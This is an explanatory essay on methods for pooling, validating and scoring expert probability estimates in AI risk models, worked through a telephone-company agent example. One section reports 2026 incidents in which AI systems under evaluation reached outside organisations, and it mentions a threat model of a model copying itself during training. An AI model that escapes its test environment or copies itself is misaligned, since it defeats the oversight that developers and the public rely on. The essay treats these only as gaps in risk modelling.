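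The model also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose pool gets the highest combined score on the seed questions. This often leaves out experts with good scores. Cooke doesn't regard them as rejected, because a smaller group already captures what they know. He objects to searching instead for whatever weights give the best pool, because those weights would look haphazard and experts could try to game them. With his formula, experts get the best expected score in the long run by stating what they really believe.

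A variation calculates a separate information score for each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar subject loses weight only on that question. This would suit a group that includes both engineers and hospital managers.

The accuracy score depends heavily on the number of questions. If the bold expert had made the same proportion of mistakes on ten questions instead of twenty, the score would have been 0.10 instead of 0.006. The weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the questions that matter, which researchers have to test separately.

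### Extremising

For a yes-or-no question, the pooling rules above keep the combined probability between the lowest and highest individual probabilities, but sometimes it should fall outside that range. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a doctor who is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident about the same dose. Averaging would slightly lower the doctor's confidence, but the colleague's support seems a reason to raise it.

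Extremising moves a pooled probability away from one half by raising the odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

o′ = oᵃ

With *a* = 2, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94 and a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.06.

Extremising makes sense when the experts have different evidence. Suppose three engineers each start out 50% confident that a new check works. Each runs a different test and ends up at 0.8. Each test has multiplied the odds by 4, so someone who saw all three results would have odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, or a probability of 0.98. That is the same as extremising with *a* = 3. But if the engineers had all read the same test report, the answer should stay at 0.8, because extremising would count that one piece of evidence three times.

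Real groups usually fall between these cases. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that Satopää and colleagues estimated the best value of *a* for their data as between 1.161 and 3.921. This range makes a large difference for rare events. It would turn the company's pooled 0.046 into anything from 0.029 to about 0.000007. Without a record of similar forecasts by similar experts, the company couldn't justify any particular value of *a*.

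Experts who have been through a Delphi or IDEA exercise have already shared much of their evidence, so there is less reason to extremise their answers, and even less reason to extremise those of language models. Murray and colleagues gave one language model five different expert profiles and took the arithmetic mean of its estimates. The five profiles draw on the same training, so their estimates are not independent even when they agree.

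Moving a pooled probability away from one half can also move it in the wrong direction. Suppose the three engineers each start with a probability of 0.1 that a check is faulty, and a separate test raises each engineer's probability to 0.25. Each test has tripled the odds, so the combined evidence raises the odds from 1/9 to 3, a probability of 0.75. Extremising the pooled 0.25 with *a* = 3 would instead lower it to 0.04, even though all the evidence pointed towards a fault. Analysts should therefore measure the move from the experts' shared starting point, which is rarely one half for an unusual failure.

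### Pooling links or whole paths

The company also has to decide when to pool the experts' probabilities. Suppose a path has two links, and an optimist gives each a probability of 0.1 while a pessimist gives each 0.9. Averaging the probabilities for each link and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying each expert's probabilities first and then averaging the results gives (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41.

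Pooling whole paths suits experts who disagree about how the world works. The optimist may think the company's engineers understand the agent, while the pessimist may think nobody does. Under either view, the two links are both likely or both unlikely, and multiplying averages ignores this connection. When the answer is 0.41, the second link has a probability of 0.5 before anything happens but 0.41/0.5 = 0.82 once the first link has happened, because the first failure is evidence that the pessimist is right. This is why Murray and colleagues draw all the values in a round of their simulation from the same expert.

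Averaging the experts' probabilities for each link before multiplying can also make the answer too high. If one expert gives two links probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both put the probability of the whole path at 0.09. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each link and 0.25 for the path.

Elkin and Pettigrew explain that even if every expert thinks two events are independent, an arithmetic mean of their opinions usually makes the events dependent. Dietrich and List reply that a pool shouldn't have to keep every judgement of independence, only those that reflect how the system works. If the checks share no equipment or data, for example, the pool should keep them independent. Here, the dependence comes from uncertainty about which expert is right, so it seems reasonable to keep it.

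The geometric mean of odds gives 0.17 if the analyst asks only whether the whole path happens, but 0.25 if the analyst pools all four combinations of the two links happening or not. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) includes the general result that logarithmic pooling over the full set of combinations keeps the links independent if every expert treats them as independent. The company should therefore record what it pooled as well as the rule it used.

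Pooling links first is better when different specialists estimate different links. It is often the only option, because the hospital manager may have no opinion about the agent. It also works well when experts' disagreements about one link are unrelated to their disagreements about the next. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, develop a formal version of this approach, where a group first pools its opinions on basic events and then uses the results to work out the rest.

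### Does splitting a path into links help?

Both methods assume that splitting a path into links improves the estimate. The argument for this has five premises.

1. The path leads to harm only if every link happens, so multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole path.
2. People know more about single links than about the whole path.
3. Errors in the separate estimates partly cancel out.
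4. Experts estimate each link as if the earlier ones had really happened.
5. The paths on the map account for nearly all the risk.

If all five hold, the product should be closer to the truth than a direct estimate of the whole risk.

Premise 1 is a rule of probability. Premise 2 is plausible for the telephone company, which can test its checks and look up how hospitals coped with past outages, but has no record of an agent disrupting a hospital. To put numbers on Premise 3, suppose the path has four links and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If they all point the same way, it is wrong by a factor of sixteen. Splitting the path therefore helps only if a direct estimate would be further off than the product.

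Critics of premise 4 argue that people understate the probabilities of the later links. An engineer asked to suppose that both checks missed a harmful change may still picture an ordinary change on an ordinary day. If the engineer says 0.1 instead of 0.2 for a long outage, and the hospital manager says 0.25 instead of 0.5 for disrupted care, the final risk is a quarter of what it should be. The same mistake would lead someone undecided between the optimist and the pessimist to give the second link 0.5 instead of 0.82.

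Better questions can reduce this error. The analyst can describe the earlier failures as past events, show the experts an actual change that fooled both checks, and ask what must have gone wrong before asking what happens next. The analyst can also ask how likely the later event is without the condition. If the experts give the same answer with and without it for events that ought to be related, they have probably ignored the condition. Direct estimates have the same difficulty, since anyone who makes one has to imagine the same chain of unlikely events with less help.

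The objection to premise 5 is harder to answer. Adding up the paths on the map leaves out every path that nobody drew. Analysts can include a leak term, which is the probability that the harm comes about in some other way:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − leak)

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models need such a term but set it to zero for simplicity. If the telephone company's mapped path has a probability of 0.0003 and its experts put the leak at 0.0005, the total is 0.0008, most of which comes from unmapped paths. A critic could say that the company has only moved its guess. Its defenders can answer that the guess is now visible, whereas in a direct estimate it would be hidden inside a single number.

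The company can also ask the experts to estimate the whole risk directly, then compare that with the product of the link probabilities. If the direct estimate is 0.003 and the product is 0.0003, the experts should try to explain the difference. They may have thought of a path that isn't on the map, underestimated a later link or overestimated the risk as a whole. Even if nobody can explain the difference, splitting the path into links shows which safeguard would reduce the mapped risk most, though it is less convincing as a way to estimate the total.

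### Experts who draw different maps

Sometimes experts disagree about the map itself, as the two workshop participants did over satellite phones. On one map, the phones would cut the probability of a long outage from 0.2 to 0.1. On the other, they would cut it from 0.2 to zero, because on that map a long outage can happen only if the engineers lose contact.

The analyst can keep both maps, since averaging the numbers on their arrows would produce a map that nobody believes. The analyst can then calculate the result on each map and report that satellite phones would prevent between half and all of the long outages. If preventing half is enough to justify the cost, the company can buy the phones without deciding which map is right.

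If the range doesn't settle the decision, the analyst can ask the experts how likely each map is to be right and use these probabilities as weights in an arithmetic mean. This rule is right if exactly one of the maps is correct. With equal weights, the probability of a long outage with satellite phones is 0.05. But all the maps may be wrong, so the analyst should leave some weight for that possibility or at least say that the result ignores it.

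New evidence changes the weights according to Bayes' theorem. Suppose the company buys the phones and a harmful change then gets past both checks. If a long outage follows while the engineers are in contact, the map that rules this out must be wrong, so the other gets all the weight. If no long outage follows, the weights shift only from 50:50 to about 53:47, because that result was likely on both maps.

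### Simulations with a distribution for each link

The telephone company could also run a Monte Carlo simulation, as Murray and colleagues do, with a distribution for each link instead of a single number. In one round, the computer might draw 0.25 for a harmful change, 0.04 for a miss by both checks, 0.15 for a long outage and 0.6 for disrupted care, which multiply to a yearly risk of 0.0009. The results of many rounds show how wide the range of plausible answers is. Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities because they can take many shapes but always stay between 0 and 1.

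The computer can also pick one of the three experts at random in each round. If the other links stay fixed, about a third of the rounds give a yearly risk of 0.00012, a third give 0.0012 and a third give 0.012. The average is 0.0044, as with the arithmetic mean, and the middle result is 0.0012, as with the median. No expert's answer leads to a risk near 0.0044, so reporting only the average would be misleading. It would be better to show the three clusters and explain what each expert believes.

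Even a wide range from a simulation can be too narrow, because it reflects only the uncertainty that the experts put into the distributions. Running more rounds doesn't add a missing path or correct a wrong arrow.

### Intervals and belief functions

The analyst can also avoid reducing the answers to one probability. The simplest alternative is an interval from the lowest answer to the highest, which is 0.004 to 0.4 for the two checks. The yearly risk to hospital care is then between 0.00012 and 0.012.

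The group can use the interval to set prices for a bet, just as a single engineer can use a range. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if both checks miss. If the group buys it for at most 0.4 cents and sells it for at least 40 cents, none of the three experts would think either trade a bad deal, which Elkin and Pettigrew count as an advantage. If the group used the arithmetic mean, it might pay 14.8 cents for a ticket that the developer thinks is worth 0.4 cents.

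The interval's weakness is that it depends only on the lowest and highest answers. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) describes a group in which one expert gives a probability close to 0, another gives one close to 1, and the rest agree on a value in between. The interval then covers almost every possible probability and doesn't show that the other experts agree. An analyst who reports an interval should therefore also show how many experts gave each answer.

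Kutej and Rass (2026) collected about 370 candidate publications for *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* and found that probabilistic methods are still the most common. The alternatives they mention include probability boxes, which put an upper and a lower limit on a whole distribution, and evidence theory, which uses belief functions. They also warn that when people don't know which outcomes are possible, they can't give meaningful ranges either.

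A belief function lets an expert leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose an engineer is judging whether a harmful change would cause a long outage. The engineer thinks the evidence gives 0.1 of support to a long outage and 0.6 to no long outage, and can't assign the remaining 0.3 to either. The belief in a long outage is 0.1, the support specifically for it. Its plausibility is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, the support that doesn't rule it out. With an ordinary probability, the engineer would have to divide the 0.3 between the two outcomes.

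The standard way to combine belief functions, Dempster's rule, multiplies the experts' support, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. This can give badly wrong results when experts disagree strongly. Suppose an engineer investigating an outage assigns 0.99 of the support to an expired licence and 0.01 to a software bug, while a colleague assigns 0.99 to a power fault and 0.01 to the bug. The bug is the only explanation that both allow, so the rule makes it certain, although both thought it very unlikely. Murray and colleagues accept that belief functions represent uncertainty well but chose a Bayesian network, partly because belief functions can require a lot of computation.

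The interval is most useful to the telephone company as a sign that it needs a test, because a regulator's limit of 0.002 a year falls well inside the range from 0.00012 to 0.012, and the company can measure what the experts disagree about. It could run 50 harmful changes, as similar as possible to the ones the agent makes, through copies of both checks. The developer's answer implies that both checks would miss about 0.2 changes on average, the network engineer's implies 2 and the tester's 20, so even this small trial would show that at least one of them was badly wrong.

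## Testing whether a map is complete and repeatable

A trial of 50 harmful changes would show the telephone company which expert's estimate of one number was closest, but not whether its map lacks a path, because the company can only run trials on links that someone has drawn. To test the map itself, the company has to ask whether it contains the paths that matter, whether another team would draw the same map, and whether its arrows represent real links.

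A good result on accuracy, completeness or repeatability is weak evidence of a good result on the other two. Two teams of network engineers could draw identical maps that both leave out the hospital, and a map whose arrows are all correct can still lack the path that leads to the next outage.

| Question | Useful evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map contain the paths that matter? | Incidents that the team didn't know about when it drew the map, and paths that a second team found | Many incidents go unreported, and two teams can have the same blind spot |
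| Would another team draw the same map? | Separate analyses of the same system | Teams with the same training may agree for that reason alone |
| Are the arrows true? | Experiments, such as a drill in which engineers lose their phones, and records of similar events | A drill may differ from a real outage |

Running a simulation on the map, as Abdelgawad and Gonzalez did for telecoms failures, does not test whether the map is complete or repeatable, because the simulation uses the arrows already drawn. Whether the numbers on the arrows are well calibrated is a separate question.

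### A car that won't start

The easiest way to look for missing paths is to show experts the map and ask what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, give a reason to doubt that this works well. They studied how people judge a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had major branches for causes such as ignition faults, fuel system faults and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems". One group saw this tree and estimated how many of 100 imagined cases of a car not starting belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the major branches.

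The second group, which saw the shorter tree, should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems". As an invented example, suppose people who see the full tree assign 40 cases to the three branches missing from the shorter one and 8 to "all other problems". People who see the shorter tree should assign 48 cases to "all other problems". If they assign only 20, the other 28 have gone to the remaining branches, which now look more important than they are.

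Fischhoff and colleagues found that students were insensitive to branches missing from a fault tree, and so were garage mechanics, even though mechanics know that ignitions fail. Experts on a new AI agent have far less experience of its failures than mechanics have of car failures, so there is little reason to expect them to do better. If the telephone company's experts put the leak term (the probability of harm by some path that isn't on the map) at 0.0005 after studying the map, that figure is probably too low.

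The experiment differs somewhat from a review because people had to divide cases among the branches they were shown. Reviewers asked only to find gaps might notice more of them.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations for the effect. Each would require a different remedy.

- Availability means that people underrate causes that don't come easily to mind. The company could ask reviewers to list their own causes before they see the map.
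- Ambiguity means that people aren't sure which causes belong under which branch. A definition for each branch would help.
- Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The company could tell reviewers that the map is a draft with gaps.

The company could also test its reviewers by deleting some known paths from a copy of the map and counting how many they restore. If they restore only one in three, they probably miss at least two-thirds of the paths that the team left out by accident, since those are unlikely to be easier to spot.

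### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

To find out whether another team would draw the same map, someone has to pay for a second analysis. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, has coordinated comparisons of this kind for the chemical industry. Eleven teams from several countries took part in the first, from 1988 to 1990. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the teams' results differed greatly, but that the exercise couldn't examine the reasons in enough detail.

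The ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, tried to find those reasons. Seven teams analysed the same ammonia store, which had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to load and unload. All the teams had the same documents, visited the plant and could question its staff.

The teams did best at finding the main accidents. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the teams used different methods and produced lists that differed substantially in detail, but that every team identified the most important events. They add that the methods differ widely in how well they reveal possible hazards and preventive measures. Chemical engineers also have checklists, drawn from decades of accidents, that analysts of a new AI agent lack.

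Six teams then estimated how often each of 11 agreed accidents would happen, and for some accidents the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. The teams had often analysed different things under the same name. For one pipeline, they assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres. They also disagreed about how much of the year equipment was in use and which causes of failure to include, and some took different figures from the same database. The coordinators then set the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again.

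| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | After the teams shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Break or disconnection at the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Break or disconnection at the truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Complete rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

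Lauridsen and colleagues say the remaining gap is basically a factor of 10 to 100, except at the truck's unloading arm. The table shows that this understates the gap. For the unloading arm, one team split the accident into four causes but found data for only one. Its guesses for the other three accounted for most of its result. The gap for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

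The two rounds show roughly how much of the disagreement came from different descriptions of the accident and how much from different data. When the gap is measured in factors of ten, the shared assumptions removed about 80% of it for the 10-inch pipe, 57% for the 4-inch pipe and only 6% for the truck's unloading arm. In a qualitative judgement, Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the failure rates for pipes, unloading arms and tanks.

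The refrigerated tank shows why definitions matter. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the tank vanished and released all its ammonia at once. Others assumed the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the ammonia, and one team assumed 40% of the roof failed. A local authority that received only one of these reports would have had no reason to suspect that other teams had read the phrase differently.

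Some disagreements were about facts. When a ship's tank spills ammonia onto water, part of it dissolves and part evaporates into a poisonous cloud. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60% because experts hadn't settled the question. An experiment could help narrow that range in a way that a better definition couldn't.

The teams agreed more about which accidents were most likely than about how likely they were. Lauridsen and colleagues report that in the first round, all six teams that calculated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident. The seventh team ranked it among the most likely, using a method that counted how many independent failures each accident required but ignored how strong each safeguard was. The telephone company would make a similar mistake if it counted two checks without finding out whether both used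 the same inventory.

These differences could change decisions. For the rupture of a pressurised tank in calm weather, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas would still kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A planner who used that distance to decide where people could live would draw a very different zone depending on which team the plant had hired. The planner could not have seen this from one team's margin of error. Lauridsen and colleagues describe an earlier European exercise in which each team's stated range was much narrower than the spread between teams.

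### What two maps reveal about a third

The telephone company could have two teams map the agent's risks separately and use the overlap to estimate how many paths both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 paths and the other finds 15, with 10 on both maps. The second team found half of the first team's paths. If it also found half of all paths, the total is 15 / 0.5 = 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five are missing from both maps.

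This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that all paths are equally easy to find. If both teams think of the obvious paths and overlook the strange ones, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. The company could reduce this problem by choosing teams with different backgrounds, such as network engineers and hospital staff. It would also have to match the teams' paths carefully, since ASSURANCE showed that two teams can use one name for different accidents.

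### Validation advice for Impact Chains

Few organisations will pay for two maps, so most rely on reviewers. In their guidelines for Impact Chains, Pittore and colleagues advise teams to check a map for completeness, thematic quality and bias. The team checks completeness by comparing the map with expert knowledge, data and published research, and avoids adding so much detail that readers lose the main points. Thematic quality covers whether the items are relevant, the causes and effects follow logically, and the team has recorded why it included each arrow and how confident it is in each one.

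The guidelines recommend limiting bias by combining sources with different weaknesses. Experts have personal perspectives, workshops bring in the biases of everyone who attends, scientific articles appear late, and data may be scarce or poor.

The guidelines then describe two ways to validate the map. In a technical consultation, specialists examine all or part of it in interviews, focus groups or workshops, and the team revises it. The team can also present the map, perhaps in a simplified version, to a wider audience that includes decision-makers and future users, to learn whether it is understandable and relevant. In either case, the team records the comments, the changes and the reasons for them.

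This review should catch many false arrows and unclear labels. For example, the telephone company could send the hospital part of its map to a nurse, who would know that the emergency radios don't work in the basement. The review is a weaker test of completeness, because the reviewers start from someone else's map, like the mechanics with the shortened tree. Showing them a simplified version could make gaps even harder to notice. The validation steps also don't have a second team draw its own map, so they can't show whether the result is repeatable.

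### What 22 experts concluded about AI risk models

The 22 experts at a workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues considered validation and updating among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. Analysts usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with events, as they can with flood records. But the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, records of near misses are poor, and waiting for the evidence would defeat the purpose of the models. The participants didn't resolve this problem, but they proposed some partial checks.

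In sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies each input to see how much the result changes. In the telephone example with two independent checks, suppose the probability of a long outage is between 0.02 and 0.6, and the probability that an outage disrupts care is between 0.4 and 0.6. The yearly risk ranges from 0.00003 to 0.0009 when the analyst varies the first probability, but only from 0.00024 to 0.00036 when the analyst varies the second. The company should therefore study the network before the hospital.

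Participants also suggested checking whether the inputs keep the same ranking of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Analysts can measure importance with Shapley values, which credit each input with the average amount it adds to the result across every possible sequence of adding the inputs. A stable ranking shows that the model is internally coherent, but not that it is right. The company's event tree could pass both checks and still put the risk at 0.0003 when a shared inventory raises the actual risk to 0.0011.

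Partial validation tests one piece of a risk model against new evidence. For example, researchers can run a trial to measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a task, then compare the result with the figure used in the risk model. They have to compare them before updating the risk model with the result, or the two figures will match automatically.

The participants expected the field to need several models of the same risk. If models with different assumptions give different estimates of total damage but point to the same safeguard as the most helpful, a company can act on that shared result. But models that use different kinds of diagram can be hard to compare, and models can produce the same result because they share a mistake.

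The workshop found no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, so many current estimates may be lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can show that a risk exceeds a limit, but not that it is below it. If the telephone company's mapped paths add up to 0.0008 a year, a regulator with a limit of 0.001 still doesn't know whether the agent complies.

Jackson and colleagues think it is more feasible to track the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for them and a level of confidence. The company might record that both checks rely on an accurate inventory, that an engineer last inspected it in March, and that confidence is medium. It would reopen that entry if it installed new equipment or if either check missed a change. The participants didn't agree on how often to update a model, but most thought an update should follow events such as the release of a much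 more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. A fixed schedule alone could leave a model out of date for months.

### Testing a map against past incidents

Another way to look for missing paths is to check whether the map contains a path for each incident on a list. To make the test fair, the team should first save a dated version of the map. Someone else should then choose incidents that the team didn't use to build the map, and decide what counts as a match before checking them, because an arrow as general as one from "AI system fails" to "people suffer harm" would match almost any incident.

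An incident with no path on the map proves that the map has a gap. A match is much weaker evidence, for three reasons.

The first is under-reporting. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that developers tend to publicise good results but not failures. A map could therefore match every known incident and still omit the paths that led to bad settings which engineers quietly reversed. On a night with no engineer on duty, one of those settings could cause a long outage.

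Hindsight also makes maps look better than they were. Someone who knows how an incident unfolded can easily find arrows that seem to predict it, including arrows that the team drew to show something else. Teams add paths after an incident, as they should, but they can't then count that incident as one the map predicted.

The AI's contribution to an incident is often unclear. Jackson and colleagues note that incident records may show what happened but not which tools or AI capabilities played a part. Registers of software vulnerabilities usually omit AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. Suppose the telephone company's agent proposes a bad setting and a tired engineer approves it. The company might log this as human error, and an analyst searching for AI incidents would miss it. A journalist could also make the opposite mistake and blame the agent for an outage that the engineer would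 have caused anyway.

### AI systems that reached outside organisations during testing

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that systems under evaluation had reached outside organisations. These incidents started with a test rather than a customer's ordinary use or a criminal's attack. The table shows whether three 2025 works on AI risk included internal testing as an initiating event. The comparison is the author's own.

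| Work from 2025 | Where the paths start | Is internal testing an initiating event? |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues' nine cyber models | A person or group decides to attack | No |
| Mylius's analysis of a research agent | An agent that works inside an AI company might send confidential code outside | Not quite, because the agent is doing research and isn't under evaluation |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' assessment by aspects | Any property of the AI system or its surroundings that assessors examine | Only if assessors count the test setup as part of the surroundings |

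Mylius came closest to covering the 2026 incidents, by recognising that harm could begin inside the developer's offices. Koessler and Schuett had drawn a similar path in 2023, in their bow-tie diagram of a model that copies itself during or just after training. The nine cyber models cannot represent the 2026 incidents because their calculation starts with the number of attackers.

That criticism is fair to make of anyone who treats the nine models as a complete account of cyber risk from AI. It is less fair as a criticism of the models themselves, because Murray and colleagues built them to study deliberate misuse. Like any check against incidents, the comparison also relies on hindsight, since it looks for a path that is now known to matter, and three works can't represent everything published that year. An analyst would also have to decide how far each incident resulted from the AI system's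 tendencies and how far from the way people had set up the test.

The telephone company's event tree has the same gap, because it begins after the agent enters service. The company tests new agents on a copy of the network. If someone leaves the copy connected to the real network, a harmful setting could take effect without passing either check. Suppose the probability of this is 0.001 a year and the later links stay the same. The risk to hospital care by this path is then 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001 a year, a third of the 0.0003 on the original path. Every extra trial the company runs to improve its estimates would add to this risk.

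### Is an incomplete map still useful?

People who draw these maps often argue that drawing them exposes assumptions, even if the map is incomplete. This is plausible, because an engineer who has to draw an arrow from an outage to a hospital must decide what happens in between, and may realise that nobody has asked whether the hospital has radios.

ASSURANCE provides some of the best evidence for this benefit, but the benefit there came from comparing several analyses. Each team had built a detailed analysis without discovering that others would assume a different length of pipe or a different kind of rupture. The coordinators uncovered those assumptions by comparing the analyses and asking why they differed. A company that draws only one map may not get the same benefit.

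The Guayaquil workshops offer weaker support because the researchers didn't compare them with ordinary meetings. Mylius's analysis also offers weaker support because the safety case it improved on was only a sketch.

However, the car experiment suggests that a neat diagram can also make people less aware of what is missing. A telephone company with a tidy map may stop looking, whereas without a map it would at least know that it hadn't examined the risk.

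A direct test would randomly assign groups to either map or discuss the same system for the same length of time. Judges who didn't know which groups had drawn maps could then count the hidden assumptions and real paths each group found.

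## Testing whether the estimates are accurate

The telephone company's map could be complete and still have the wrong numbers on its arrows. The company can't check the figure of 0.0003 a year directly, but it can test the people who supplied it by asking them other questions with known answers.

### Calibration on seed questions

An expert is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. To measure this, an analyst groups the expert's forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the events in each group occurred. For quantities, the Classical Model's accuracy score is similarly based on how often the true values fall within the expert's stated ranges.

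Seed questions have known answers against which experts' estimates can be checked. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a food-poisoning study at the CDC, the American public-health agency. Researchers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the true answer was 200.

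An expert's 90% ranges should miss the true answer about one time in ten. Three misses in ten are only weak evidence of poor calibration, since a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly about 7% of the time. The same expert would miss seven or more in less than one of every 100,000 sets of ten questions.

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. A company that picks one expert by reputation and skips the seed questions will probably pick someone whose ranges aren't statistically accurate.

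### The Brier score

For yes-or-no events, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Suppose an engineer predicts whether each of four bad settings will cause a long outage on a test copy of the network.

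| Trial | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The gaps add up to 0.50, so the score is 0.125. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means experts get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. An engineer who thinks an outage has a probability of 0.2 can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, 0.20 by saying 0, and 0.25 by saying 0.5.

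A good score takes more than calibration. Suppose the first check misses 10% of harmful changes. An expert who says 0.1 every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. A second expert knows where the company's inventory is out of date, and says 0.42 for the fifth of changes that fall in those places and 0.02 for the rest. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.064 because they separate the dangerous changes from the safe ones. Statisticians call this resolution, and they split the score into three parts:

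Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so 0 is best. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. The second expert's parts are 0, 0.026 and 0.09.

### A year without a failure

Suppose one expert estimates the probability of disrupted hospital care at 0.0003 a year and another estimates it at 0.003. If the year passes without a disruption, their Brier scores are 0.00000009 and 0.000009, and a third expert who said a disruption was impossible gets a perfect score of 0.

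This is almost no evidence about which expert was right. Someone who began the year undecided between the first two experts should end it favouring the lower estimate by 1.003 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 1,100 years without a disruption. The company could try to get the same evidence in one year from 1,100 similar companies, but this wouldn't work if they all use the same agent and so tend to fail together.

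A single disruption would be far more informative, since it would favour the higher estimate by ten to one. The Brier score would hardly reflect this, because the two experts would score 0.9994 and 0.9940. The logarithmic score suits rare events better. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened, so the two would score −8.1 and −5.8, and the expert who said "impossible" would score minus infinity. The practical alternative to waiting for a disaster is to score experts on more common events and hope that the scores also indicate how well they estimate rare ones.

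### Performance weights against equal weights

The Classical Model gives more weight to experts who did well on seed questions, in the hope that they will also do well on the questions of interest. These weights naturally look good on the seed questions, which were used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017) found in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of 33 studies.

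Cross-validation is a fairer test because it sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the pool on the rest. With ten questions, an analyst can choose eight in 45 ways. The analyst calculates the weights from each set of eight and scores the pool on the other two, then averages the 45 results. Colson and Cooke did this for all 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later extended the set to 49.

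| | 33 studies | 49 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 320 | 530 |
| Seed questions | 369 | 580 |
| Studies in which performance weights did better | 26 | 42 |
| Probability of so many wins by luck | 0.001 | 0.0000002 |

"Better" here means a higher combined score, which is statistical accuracy multiplied by information. In the 49 studies, the combined score was typically 1.63 times as high with performance weights. The ratio was 2.0 in studies where one expert received all the weight and 1.4 in the others, so the method helps most when a panel has one very good member and the seed questions identify that person.

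The advantage of performance weights over equal weights comes entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, performance weights had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5, so neither figure is alarming. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information, which is about the same as halving the width of a 90% range. For a planner who needs a usable estimate, the narrower ranges are worth the lower accuracy, but a regulator who mainly wants to avoid unpleasant surprises might prefer the wider ones.

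Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights gives much of the improvement in single best estimates and needs no seed questions. In the data of Cooke and colleagues, the simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, typically gave an estimate 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as far as the median of a performance-weighted pool. For the ground beef question, averaging the medians gave 533, while both pools came close to the true value of 200. The 1.65 overstates the advantage of performance weights, because the same questions were used to set and test them. A company that can't find good seed questions should still ask experts for ranges and pool the distributions.

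### Objections to the weights

Robert Clemen first questioned whether the weights would work on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

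Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose an expert does well on nine questions and terribly on the tenth. With the tenth removed, the expert's record looks excellent, so they get a large weight for the question they got wrong. This criticism is sound. Colson and Cooke also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's values and those in the published database, and note that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software.

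Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model and is an author of both the cross-validation and its update, so independent tests would be more convincing. Other researchers can run them because the data are public.

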